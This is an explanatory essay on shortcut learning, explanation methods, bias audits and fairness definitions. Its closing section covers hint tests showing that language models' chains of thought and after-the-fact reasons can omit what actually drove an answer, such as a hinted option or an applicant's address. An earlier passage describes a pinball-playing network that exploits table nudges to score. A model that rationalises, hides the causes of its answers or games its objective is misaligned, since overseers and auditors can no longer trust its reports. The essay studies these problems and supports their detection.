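Training reduces a model's error on its examples, and any signal that predicts the label can help reduce it. Suppose developers training a model to detect a lung disease collect 1,000 X-rays of ill patients from one hospital, which prints a letter in the corner of every image, and 1,000 X-rays of healthy patients from another, which prints nothing. The letter is easy to detect and always predicts the label, while the signs of disease in the lungs may be faint. Once the model has learned to use the letter, it makes no more mistakes on the training data, so training doesn't correct its reliance on the letter.

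The developers then test the model on 400 images they had set aside. The letter predicts the label in all 400, so the model scores 100%. A larger test set from the same two hospitals would give the same result. At a third hospital that prints the letter on every X-ray, the model would report the disease in everyone.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists real examples of wrong signals, including pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the patient's position in chest X-rays. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites researchers who detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a set of speech recordings. The recordings of patients and healthy people probably differed in something other than speech, such as background noise. *Model Science* (2025) notes that models that learn without labels can also use shortcuts.

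### Wolves in snow and horses with a tag

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they deliberately trained a faulty model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, and LIME highlighted the snow. This showed that an explanation can show that a model relies on the wrong signal, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a wrong signal that nobody had planted. They compared two models, an older kind of image classifier and a neural network, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate. To see what the models used, they drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels, so that the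 pixel scores add up to the output.

For a photograph of a horse, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider. The older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the older model's confidence in the answer "horse" fell by a lot, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

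The tag was easy to find once someone drew the heat maps, because text in a corner is obviously not part of a horse and the tag appeared often. A person who looks at the maps for ten random horse photographs has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The neural network had a shortcut too, and the researchers missed it when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. They found it with a program called SpRAy, which works in three steps:

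1. Draw a heat map for every image of one kind, such as all the aeroplanes.
2. Group the maps that look alike.
3. Show the groups to a person, who judges whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

The network accepted only square images, so software had filled in the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's output. For the older model's horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide photographs. A person still has to recognise that a group is suspicious, but has far fewer pictures to look at.

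Heat maps also helped Lapuschkin and colleagues find unintended behaviour in a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. The maps gave no weight to the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would end the game after a few strong nudges.

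### COVID-19 models at other hospitals

In 2020 several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these models had learned from X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another, as in the example of the printed letter. They built similar models to see what a model learns from such data.

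Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US hospital with 408 positive ones from journal figures and websites. In the second, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region of Spain. The researchers measured how often a model ranks a random patient with COVID-19 above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new X-rays from their own sources, the models trained on the two datasets scored 0.992 and 0.995. On X-rays from the other dataset, they scored 0.76 and 0.70, losing about half or more of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it also did badly on X-rays from the other dataset.

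They tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it didn't help either.

The researchers couldn't tell from the drop which shortcuts the models used, so they drew saliency maps. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, or the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed how hazy the lungs appeared, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it often also changed the side markers and the edges of the image.

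Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray confirmed that they affected the model's prediction. The marker from the positive X-ray raised the model's probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only about four had a larger effect.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that uses sex will keep some of its accuracy at the second one. A score of 0.76 may therefore overstate how well a model recognises the disease. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply X-rays from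 patients with and without COVID-19. The letter in the earlier example would then appear on both kinds of X-ray and no longer predict the disease.

### Planting a tag, stripes or a blur

Developers who overlook a fault have nothing to report, so success stories don't show how often people study an explanation and miss the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this directly in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

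They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In the training data, they added a signal to the images of a single class, such as hands of children before puberty. The signal was a visible text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, which is hard to notice. They then checked whether each model had learned the shortcut by calculating its spurious score:

spurious score = P( f(x with signal) = j, given f(x) ≠ j )

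Here f(x) is the model's answer for an image x without the signal, and j is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a model assigns 200 hand X-rays to age groups other than "before puberty", and adding the tag changes its answer to "before puberty" for 180 of them. Its spurious score is then 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

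They tested four feature attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation. One of these, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a class depends on a concept that the user chooses:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and images that don't.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers produces.
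3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept vector, which gives the direction from "no tag" to "tag".
4. For each image of the class, check whether a small step in this direction raises the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does.

For example, with only two activations, the concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8), and the class score might rise by 2 for each unit of the first activation and fall by 0.5 for each unit of the second. A step towards "tag" then changes the score at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Because this rate is positive, the tag counts towards the class for this image.

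The other kind of explanation ranks the training examples by how much they affected one prediction. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so developers estimate the effect with influence functions:

influence of xᵢ on xₜ = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

This formula estimates how fast the error ℓ on a new case xₜ would change if the training example xᵢ counted slightly more. The gradients ∇ show how the error depends on the model's parameters, and H describes how the training error curves around the trained model. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training values, 10, 20 and 60, for every case. It predicts 30 for a new case whose true value is 25. Counting the 60 slightly more would raise the prediction and the error, while counting the 10 slightly more would lower both. If ℓ is half the squared error, the formula gives +150 for the 60 and −100 for the 10.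 The estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied the method to a simpler model that imitated the network.

### Three measures of whether an explanation helps

The study used three measures, each of which compares two explanations.

| Measure | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model, image with the signal | Ideal explanation that highlights only the signal |
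| Cause for concern | Faulty model, ordinary image | Sound model, same ordinary image |
| False alarm | Sound model, image with the signal | Faulty model, same image |

A high similarity is good on the first measure and bad on the other two. If faulty and sound models have similar explanations for ordinary images, for example, someone who sees only ordinary images has no reason to be concerned. For heat maps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

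| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it, but none reliably showed that a model relied on the blur.

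They also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the plain-gradient map resembled the ideal picture of the tag slightly more for a sound model (0.76) than for a faulty one (0.71). A developer who saw the sound model's map might spend weeks removing a shortcut that the model didn't use. A tag is conspicuous whether or not a model uses it. *Feature salience* (2026), which studied watermarks and the lightness of images, concludes that explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

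The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. On the researchers' own scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the maps of faulty and sound models were only weakly similar on ordinary images. The researchers still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. This is reasonable in practice, because a developer has one model and no sound copy to compare it with, but the figures alone don't prove it.

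TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Ranking training examples could also expose a known signal, since the top examples for a tagged X-ray also had tags. But someone has to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the top examples have in common.

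### What 200 people noticed

The researchers then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The study told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others to find out for themselves. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
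|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who hadn't been told about shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

The explanations still had some effect. Without a warning, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 when people saw no explanation and 3 when they saw one. The median for the sound model stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, so people seem to have sensed a difference. With training examples, the median was 3 for both models, so these made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart. Even a 3 is only a neutral rating, and a developer with a deadline might well release a model that received it.

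TCAV may have worked best for people who knew about shortcuts because it names the concept. A bar labelled with the suspected signal is easier to understand than a bright patch on a photograph. But someone has to think of that signal first and collect pictures of it. The researchers also tried a program that looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

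### Differences that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than this study suggests. They also criticised the study's measures. In one of their tests, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1 scored by an ideal heat map.

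Their alternative uses a program instead of a person to read the explanations. For each of three signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell faulty from sound among the remaining models, given a single explanation from each. Guessing would be right half the time.

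On one set of shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples. On the other set, it was right at least 98% of the time with heat maps, even for images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to unrelated classes. People could see nothing unusual in these heat maps. The classifier did worst overall with concept-based explanations, at 57% to 74%, although these had helped people most in the earlier study. The two results are compatible because a few labelled scores are easy for people to read but give a program less information than thousands of pixels.

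Cardozo and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers look for ways to extract the hidden information. This will be difficult for shortcuts that nobody suspects. Their classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all used the same signal as those in the test. A hospital with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such collection. A program could still check for common shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this for data. Its networks first have to pass a test on differences in contrast and sharpness, and then look for those differences in collections of COVID-19 X-rays.

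Other recent work tries to summarise many explanations for a human reader, as SpRAy did. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the parts of recordings that explain a model's decisions. Audio-language models describe each part in words, and a language model extracts the recurring concepts. A person can then notice, for example, that "cough" keeps appearing in the explanations of a model that is supposed to detect happiness.

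In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted a fault by adding coughs to happy speech in the training data. The explanations located the coughs well, and the paper argues that they would have exposed the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. But in the paper's example, the explanation also gave the cough some weight for a model trained on the original recordings. The paper suggests that this was correct, because that model had probably been trained on few coughs and reacted slightly to them. A developer who sees a highlighted cough therefore needs to find out how much it changes the output.

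### Weak subgroups, edited inputs and new hospitals

A model that relies on a shortcut usually does badly on the people for whom the signal is misleading. Suppose 1,000 patients in a test set have a collapsed lung, and 800 of them already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that relies on drains might find 95% of the patients who have one and 50% of those who don't. It would find 86% overall but miss half of the patients who still need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports that performance fell on two public collections of chest X-rays when the researchers excluded images with drains.

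If the records mention drains, developers can find this subgroup by calculating the model's accuracy separately for each recorded fact. If not, a program can group images that produce similar activations in the network and list the groups with many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in each group have in common. Such searches produce false leads. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient, taken two at a time, define 760 groups. Even if the model had no weak subgroups, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would flag about 38 of them. Developers should use new data to check any weak subgroup they find.

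A subgroup search can't find a shortcut that is always right in the available data. In the printed-letter example, no healthy patient's X-ray has the letter, so it doesn't mislead the model in any subgroup. The developers have to edit the images or get new ones from elsewhere.

*UNMASK* (2026) combines subgroups with edited inputs to test text classifiers. Suppose someone suspects that a model treats the word "documentary" as a sign of a positive film review. The method first compares the model's error rates on negative reviews with and without the word. If the model labels 60 of 200 negative reviews with the word as positive, but only 80 of 800 without it, the difference is far too large to be chance (z ≈ 7.3). The method creates edited texts only after finding such a difference. These texts test whether the word itself causes the errors, since negative reviews of documentaries might also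 be milder in tone.

Editing inputs gives the clearest evidence that a model uses a signal, as with the tag on the Ferrari and the swapped markers. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a similar test in which researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 models performed as well as before. But people have to know what to edit, and explanations can suggest candidates. They did this for DeGrave and colleagues, who knew from the drop in accuracy that something was wrong but didn't know the cause.

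Explanations are therefore better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at revealing an unsuspected one. They did reveal the horse tag and the blue edges, but only experts found these, and finding the edges took a second tool. A developer who suspects a hospital tag can follow the advice of Adebayo and colleagues to choose X-rays with the tag, explain the class it accompanies, and test the tag as a concept. The developer should then remove the tag and see whether the output changes, because a sound model's heat map may highlight the tag too. A developer with no suspicion should start with data from a new hospital and a search for weak subgroups, since neither requires knowing the signal in advance.

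After finding a shortcut, developers can try to remove it from the data and retrain the model. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) does this, and measures success on test images in which the shortcut is no longer correlated with the label. This test covers only the known shortcut, and the retrained model may rely on another.

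## Finding bias

A lender that records addresses can compare approval rates by district, just as a hospital can compare a model's accuracy for patients with and without chest drains. These comparisons show whether the model treats two groups differently, but not why. An explanation may give the reason, which the lender needs in order to know what to change.

### Two districts with identical applicants

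Suppose that in each district half the applicants have above-median incomes, 20% have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. Outside district D, the lender approves everyone who hasn't missed a payment, which is 80% of applicants. Inside D, it approves only those who also have above-median incomes, which is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of applicants.

An auditor can calculate both rates from a list of decisions and addresses, but also needs the formula to find the cause. Incomes and payment records are the same in both districts, so the gap must come from the two terms that contain P. Deleting −10·P closes the gap completely, by raising the scores of applicants in D with clean records and below-median incomes, who make up 40% of the district's applicants, from 40 to 50. Deleting −10·M·P changes no decision, because the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment anyway, although this term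 looks more suspicious because it penalises people in D more heavily for the same missed payment.

The same two rates could have another cause. A lender that ignored addresses and used only 50 + 10·I − 20·M would also approve 80% outside D and 40% inside it if 60% of the applicants in D had missed a payment. This lender would have no address term to delete, so it would have to check whether the payment records are correct and whether a missed payment predicts default equally well in both districts.

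Real gaps are often smaller and take many cases to detect. If the true rates were 80% and 75%, an auditor would need about 1,100 applicants from each district for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied gender bias in lending in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, but US law doesn't let lenders consider gender and the loan data didn't include it, so the researchers had to assign genders to the borrowers.

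### Definitions of fairness

An approval gap isn't always unfair, and people disagree about when it is. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprint a 2020 article by Kusner and Loftus that describes four popular definitions:

- Unawareness: the model doesn't use the protected characteristic as an input.
- Demographic parity: P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B).
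- Equality of opportunity: P(approve | would repay, group A) = P(approve | would repay, group B).
- Individual fairness: similar people get similar outputs.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a looser version of demographic parity called the 80% rule, which says each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. District D fails the rule because its acceptance rate is only 50% of the rate outside the district.

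The loan model satisfies unawareness for ethnicity, because ethnicity isn't an input. But suppose that 70% of a minority live in D, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that incomes and payment records don't differ between the groups. The lender then approves 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52% of the minority and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72% of everyone else. The minority's approval rate is only 72% of the rate for everyone else, so the model fails the 80% rule because living in D acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Deleting proxies doesn't always solve this. Kusner and Loftus describe a parole algorithm that uses previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing. If most of the data carry bias like this, researchers must either remove nearly all of the data or keep biased inputs.

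Equality of opportunity depends on whether applicants would have repaid a loan. If everyone with a clean record would repay and everyone else would default, the lender approves all the reliable applicants outside D but only half of those inside it. If instead the applicants in D with clean records and below-median incomes would all have defaulted, the lender approves every reliable applicant inside and outside D, which satisfies the definition. The formula and the approval rates are the same in both cases, so studying the model can't reveal which one is true. The lender's own repayment records can't either, because it never lent to the applicants whose repayment differs between the two cases. It would have to approve some of them as a test, or learn how they repaid other lenders.

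In the second case, equality of opportunity holds but demographic parity fails, so an auditor has to say which definition applies. Kusner and Loftus add that meeting equality of opportunity may not be enough. If employers discriminate against people with a disability, those people may find it harder to repay loans, and the definition does not correct for this.

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, but it doesn't define who counts as similar. If two applicants differ only in address, giving them different scores is unfair unless the address is a relevant difference. Kusner and Loftus would ask whether the output would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to another group. This differs from a counterfactual explanation, which changes one input and leaves the others alone. If the applicant had belonged to another ethnic group, she might have lived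 elsewhere, so answering this requires a causal model of how ethnicity affects where people live. Several causal models can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

### A health score that predicted cost

Some biases remain hidden even from someone who understands every step of the model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk scores were in the 97th percentile or above, and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctors said.

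Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical histories. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients the program rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

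The program predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a measure of illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. By some measures of accuracy, cost still looked like a good stand-in for health.

Input scores wouldn't reveal bias that comes from what developers chose to predict. Suppose a model predicts a patient's medical costs by adding $1,000 for each chronic illness and $500 for each clinic visit in the past year. A patient with four illnesses and eight visits has a predicted cost of $8,000. So does a patient with five illnesses who could get only six appointments. Compared with having no visits, visits add $4,000 to the first prediction and $3,000 to the second. Both attributions are faithful to the model, and a doctor would see nothing odd in them, since visits do cost money. But the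 second patient is sicker and gets the same predicted cost as the first, because the developers chose to predict cost.

To find the fault, someone has to ask what the score measures and compare it with how ill patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had unusually detailed data about a program in use. They write that researchers who lack a program's training data and don't know what it was built to predict can only guess at the cause of a disparity. Knowing the cause also gave them a way to reduce the bias. Changing what the program predicted cut it by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

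### Looking for bias without group labels

Explanations might help people find bias when nobody has recorded gender or ethnicity. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested this with photographs of doctors and nurses. They trained networks on different mixtures of men and women and examined 200 GradCAM heat maps for each network. They counted a map as a sign of bias if it highlighted the face, hair or another clue to gender.

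| Training photographs | Average accuracy gap between men and women | Maps that indicated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both jobs half men, half women | 2.0 points | 32 of 200 |
| All doctors men, all nurses women | 19.4 points | 38 of 200 |
| All doctors women, all nurses men | 25.9 points | 38 of 200 |

The accuracy gap grew about tenfold, but the number of suspicious maps hardly changed. Someone who saw only the 38 maps from a badly biased network could not have known that a balanced network would produce 32.

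The maps may be more useful for deciding which labels to collect. Tong and Kagal trained another network on photographs in which basketball players were mostly men and mostly wore red. Most of its maps highlighted the jersey and shorts rather than the face. A developer who hadn't thought of clothing would then know to label the photographs by colour and compare the network's results for each colour.

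People make a related mistake with tabular data when they see a low attribution for gender or race and conclude that the model is fair. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, found that some research articles treat a low attribution as a guarantee of demographic parity. The loan model is a counterexample, since its attribution for ethnicity is zero for every applicant but the approval rates are still 52% and 72%.

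A high attribution to group membership doesn't prove unfairness either. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests, where wealthier students can pay for training and retake the exam. Suppose this adds five points to one group's scores without making them better students. A model that ignores group membership will then favour that group. Adding five points to everyone else's scores would correct this, but the model's explanations would then show that group membership affected the result.

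### Seeing the bias and following it

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that someone looking for bias may want a global explanation. But in Dodge and colleagues' 2019 study of how people judge fairness, as summarised by Goyal and colleagues, global explanations made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to think it fair. Local explanations helped people notice that the model treated cases differently.

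Goyal and colleagues then tested whether people would notice bias in a loan model and correct for it. In each of two rounds, their 350 participants saw ten applicants and judged who would repay on time. The model favoured men, predicting timely repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.67. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. Some in each group also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

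Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone who saw gender or colleges that the model failed the 80% rule. They also told some of those who saw colleges which colleges were associated with women. In the table, parity means the participants' approval rate for women divided by their approval rate for men.

| What people received | Gender shown: thought model less fair | Gender shown: parity | College shown: thought model less fair | College shown: parity |
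|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | yes | fell | no | fell |
| Told of the bias, no explanations | no | no clear change | no | no clear change |
| Told of the bias and which colleges, no explanations | – | – | yes | no clear change |
| Told of the bias, with explanations | no | no clear change | yes | rose |
| Told of the bias and which colleges, with explanations | – | – | yes | rose |

The top row is the most troubling. People who saw a bar for gender or a bar for college approved fewer women than people without explanations did. Those who saw the gender bar did so even though they recognised that the model was unfair, while those who saw the college bar didn't notice anything wrong. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations also failed to undo the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' diagnoses.

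The participants' comments suggest how this happens. Without explanations, they judged the colleges themselves, and one had never heard of a mixed college that the model counted in an applicant's favour. With explanations, some accepted the model's weighting of the colleges and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after learning about the bias, one participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

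Explanations also made people's decisions more accurate, but copying the model's bias could itself improve accuracy, because Goyal and colleagues had assigned the genders so that women in the data were more often late. A lender that measured only accuracy might therefore conclude that the explanations were working.

Telling people about the bias reversed some of the damage. When they saw colleges and explanations, parity rose in the second round, and accuracy fell by about 1% among those who also learned which colleges were associated with women. But they started from a first round in which explanations had already lowered parity. Compared with people who had received neither explanations nor warnings, those who had both were better at recognising the bias and no better at correcting it. And the lender can give such a warning only if someone has already measured the approval rates. (In every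 version, people working with the model still made fairer decisions than the model alone.)

Distrust doesn't reliably lead to fairer decisions either. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected characteristics made people think a model was less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, including when this made the results less fair. For example, a distrustful loan officer might overrule one of the model's few approvals of women. In another experiment they cite, by Wang and colleagues, explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after the model and its explanations were gone.

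### Charts that raise or lower trust

A good explanation of a biased model should make people trust it less, although companies often hope that explanations will increase trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found this pattern of lower trust among 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw seven examples from a loan model, each with an explanation. In tests, the biased model had approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One example compared a man and a woman whose inputs were identical except for gender, and only one of them got the loan.

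Among people who saw standard displays, such as SHAP and LIME charts, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was weak but statistically significant (−0.28). This seems to be because they perceived more bias in the model. Each extra point on the comprehension test went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these amount to about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each extra point of comprehension. Apart from this, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

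The researchers then ran three controlled experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making the display more complex, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

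People rightly trusted the fairer model more, and it was nearly as accurate as the biased one (79.0% against 81.4%). But people also trusted the biased model more when they saw a different chart of it, and they scored almost as well on the comprehension test. A company could therefore show that its customers understand and trust its model without reducing the bias, just by choosing a chart that makes it less noticeable.

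People's own interests mattered more than any of these changes. Participants trusted the model much more if they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them (an effect of 1.26 standard deviations). Participants could also see that sex was an input, and some considered even the fairer model discriminatory for that reason. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that people would have been less suspicious of a proxy for sex.

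### What auditors can accept as evidence

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and found seven kinds of claim about explanations and fairness. Some are general claims that explanations help to achieve fairness. Others are more specific, for example that explanations help people measure unfairness, find its source or reduce it. They found that many claims were vague, lacked a moral reason for the kind of fairness pursued, or depended on explanation methods doing things they can't do.

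Deck and colleagues also object to the aim of making people feel a system is fair. They argue that people should see a system as fair if and only if it is. One study they cite found that people judge fairness mainly by whether the decision favoured them, which makes this hard to achieve.

Explanations do help with some questions about fairness. If a regulator has already decided that lenders may not use addresses, an explanation can help establish whether a lender uses them. Counterfactuals can also expose a burden that approval rates don't measure, such as the extra change some refused applicants in D need for approval. Deck and colleagues describe research that compares groups by how much their members would have to change to get a better result.

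However, a discriminatory model can be made to produce innocent-looking explanations. Explanations can also mislead by accident, as when the district's attribution vanished because the reference applicant also lived in D. Deck and colleagues cite a formal result showing that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot detect that it is false. Auditors who can only submit inputs and see outputs are better placed, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model's fairness with only this access.

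An auditor should therefore give little weight to a reassuring explanation from the company being audited. An incriminating one deserves more attention because the company had no reason to invent it, though Tong and Kagal's balanced network shows that it could still be a false alarm. In both cases, the auditor needs to know the actual decisions, which group each person belongs to and what happened to them afterwards. If the regulator only wants to know whether outcomes differ between groups, the researchers who conclude that audits don't need explanations at all are right, but the lender will still have to find the cause before it can fix the model.

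The auditor should also choose the test cases and run them on the model the lender uses, rather than a copy prepared for the audit. If the lender says the model doesn't use addresses, the auditor can submit two applications that differ only in address, the first from inside D and the second from outside, both with a clean record and a below-median income. The model will refuse the first and approve the second.

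## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Some lenders may replace a formula with a language model that reads an applicant's whole file. An auditor can still submit two files that differ only in address, but can also ask the model why it refused one of them and get a fluent reply. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Neither the reply nor the reasoning is a record of the calculation that produced the answer, so auditors need to know how much they can learn from each.

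### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs all the text so far through its layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. The new token becomes part of the text for the next pass.

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, can help it produce the answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add these written results to get 408. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

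A reason that a language model gives after its answer can't have helped to produce that answer. The model reads the file, its own answer and the question "why?", then writes a likely continuation. Suppose it refuses a loan to an applicant in district D and explains that her spending looks unstable. An auditor resubmits her file with steadier spending, and the model still refuses her. When the auditor changes her address to one outside D, the model approves her. The explanation was plausible, and her bank statements might have supported it, but the refusal depended on her address.

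A chain of thought can also be a justification of this kind, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors, and models could still reach the correct answer, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes. If someone changes the 68 above to 78 and the model still answers 408, it did not rely on that line.

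Training does little to make a model report the causes of its answers accurately. The model learns to explain itself from text in which people explain themselves, as Anthropic suggested about Claude's account of its arithmetic. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that leads to good answers, whether or not it mentions everything that affected those answers.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied a similar test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with 12 models whose parameters are public:

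1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges that the answer depends on the hint.

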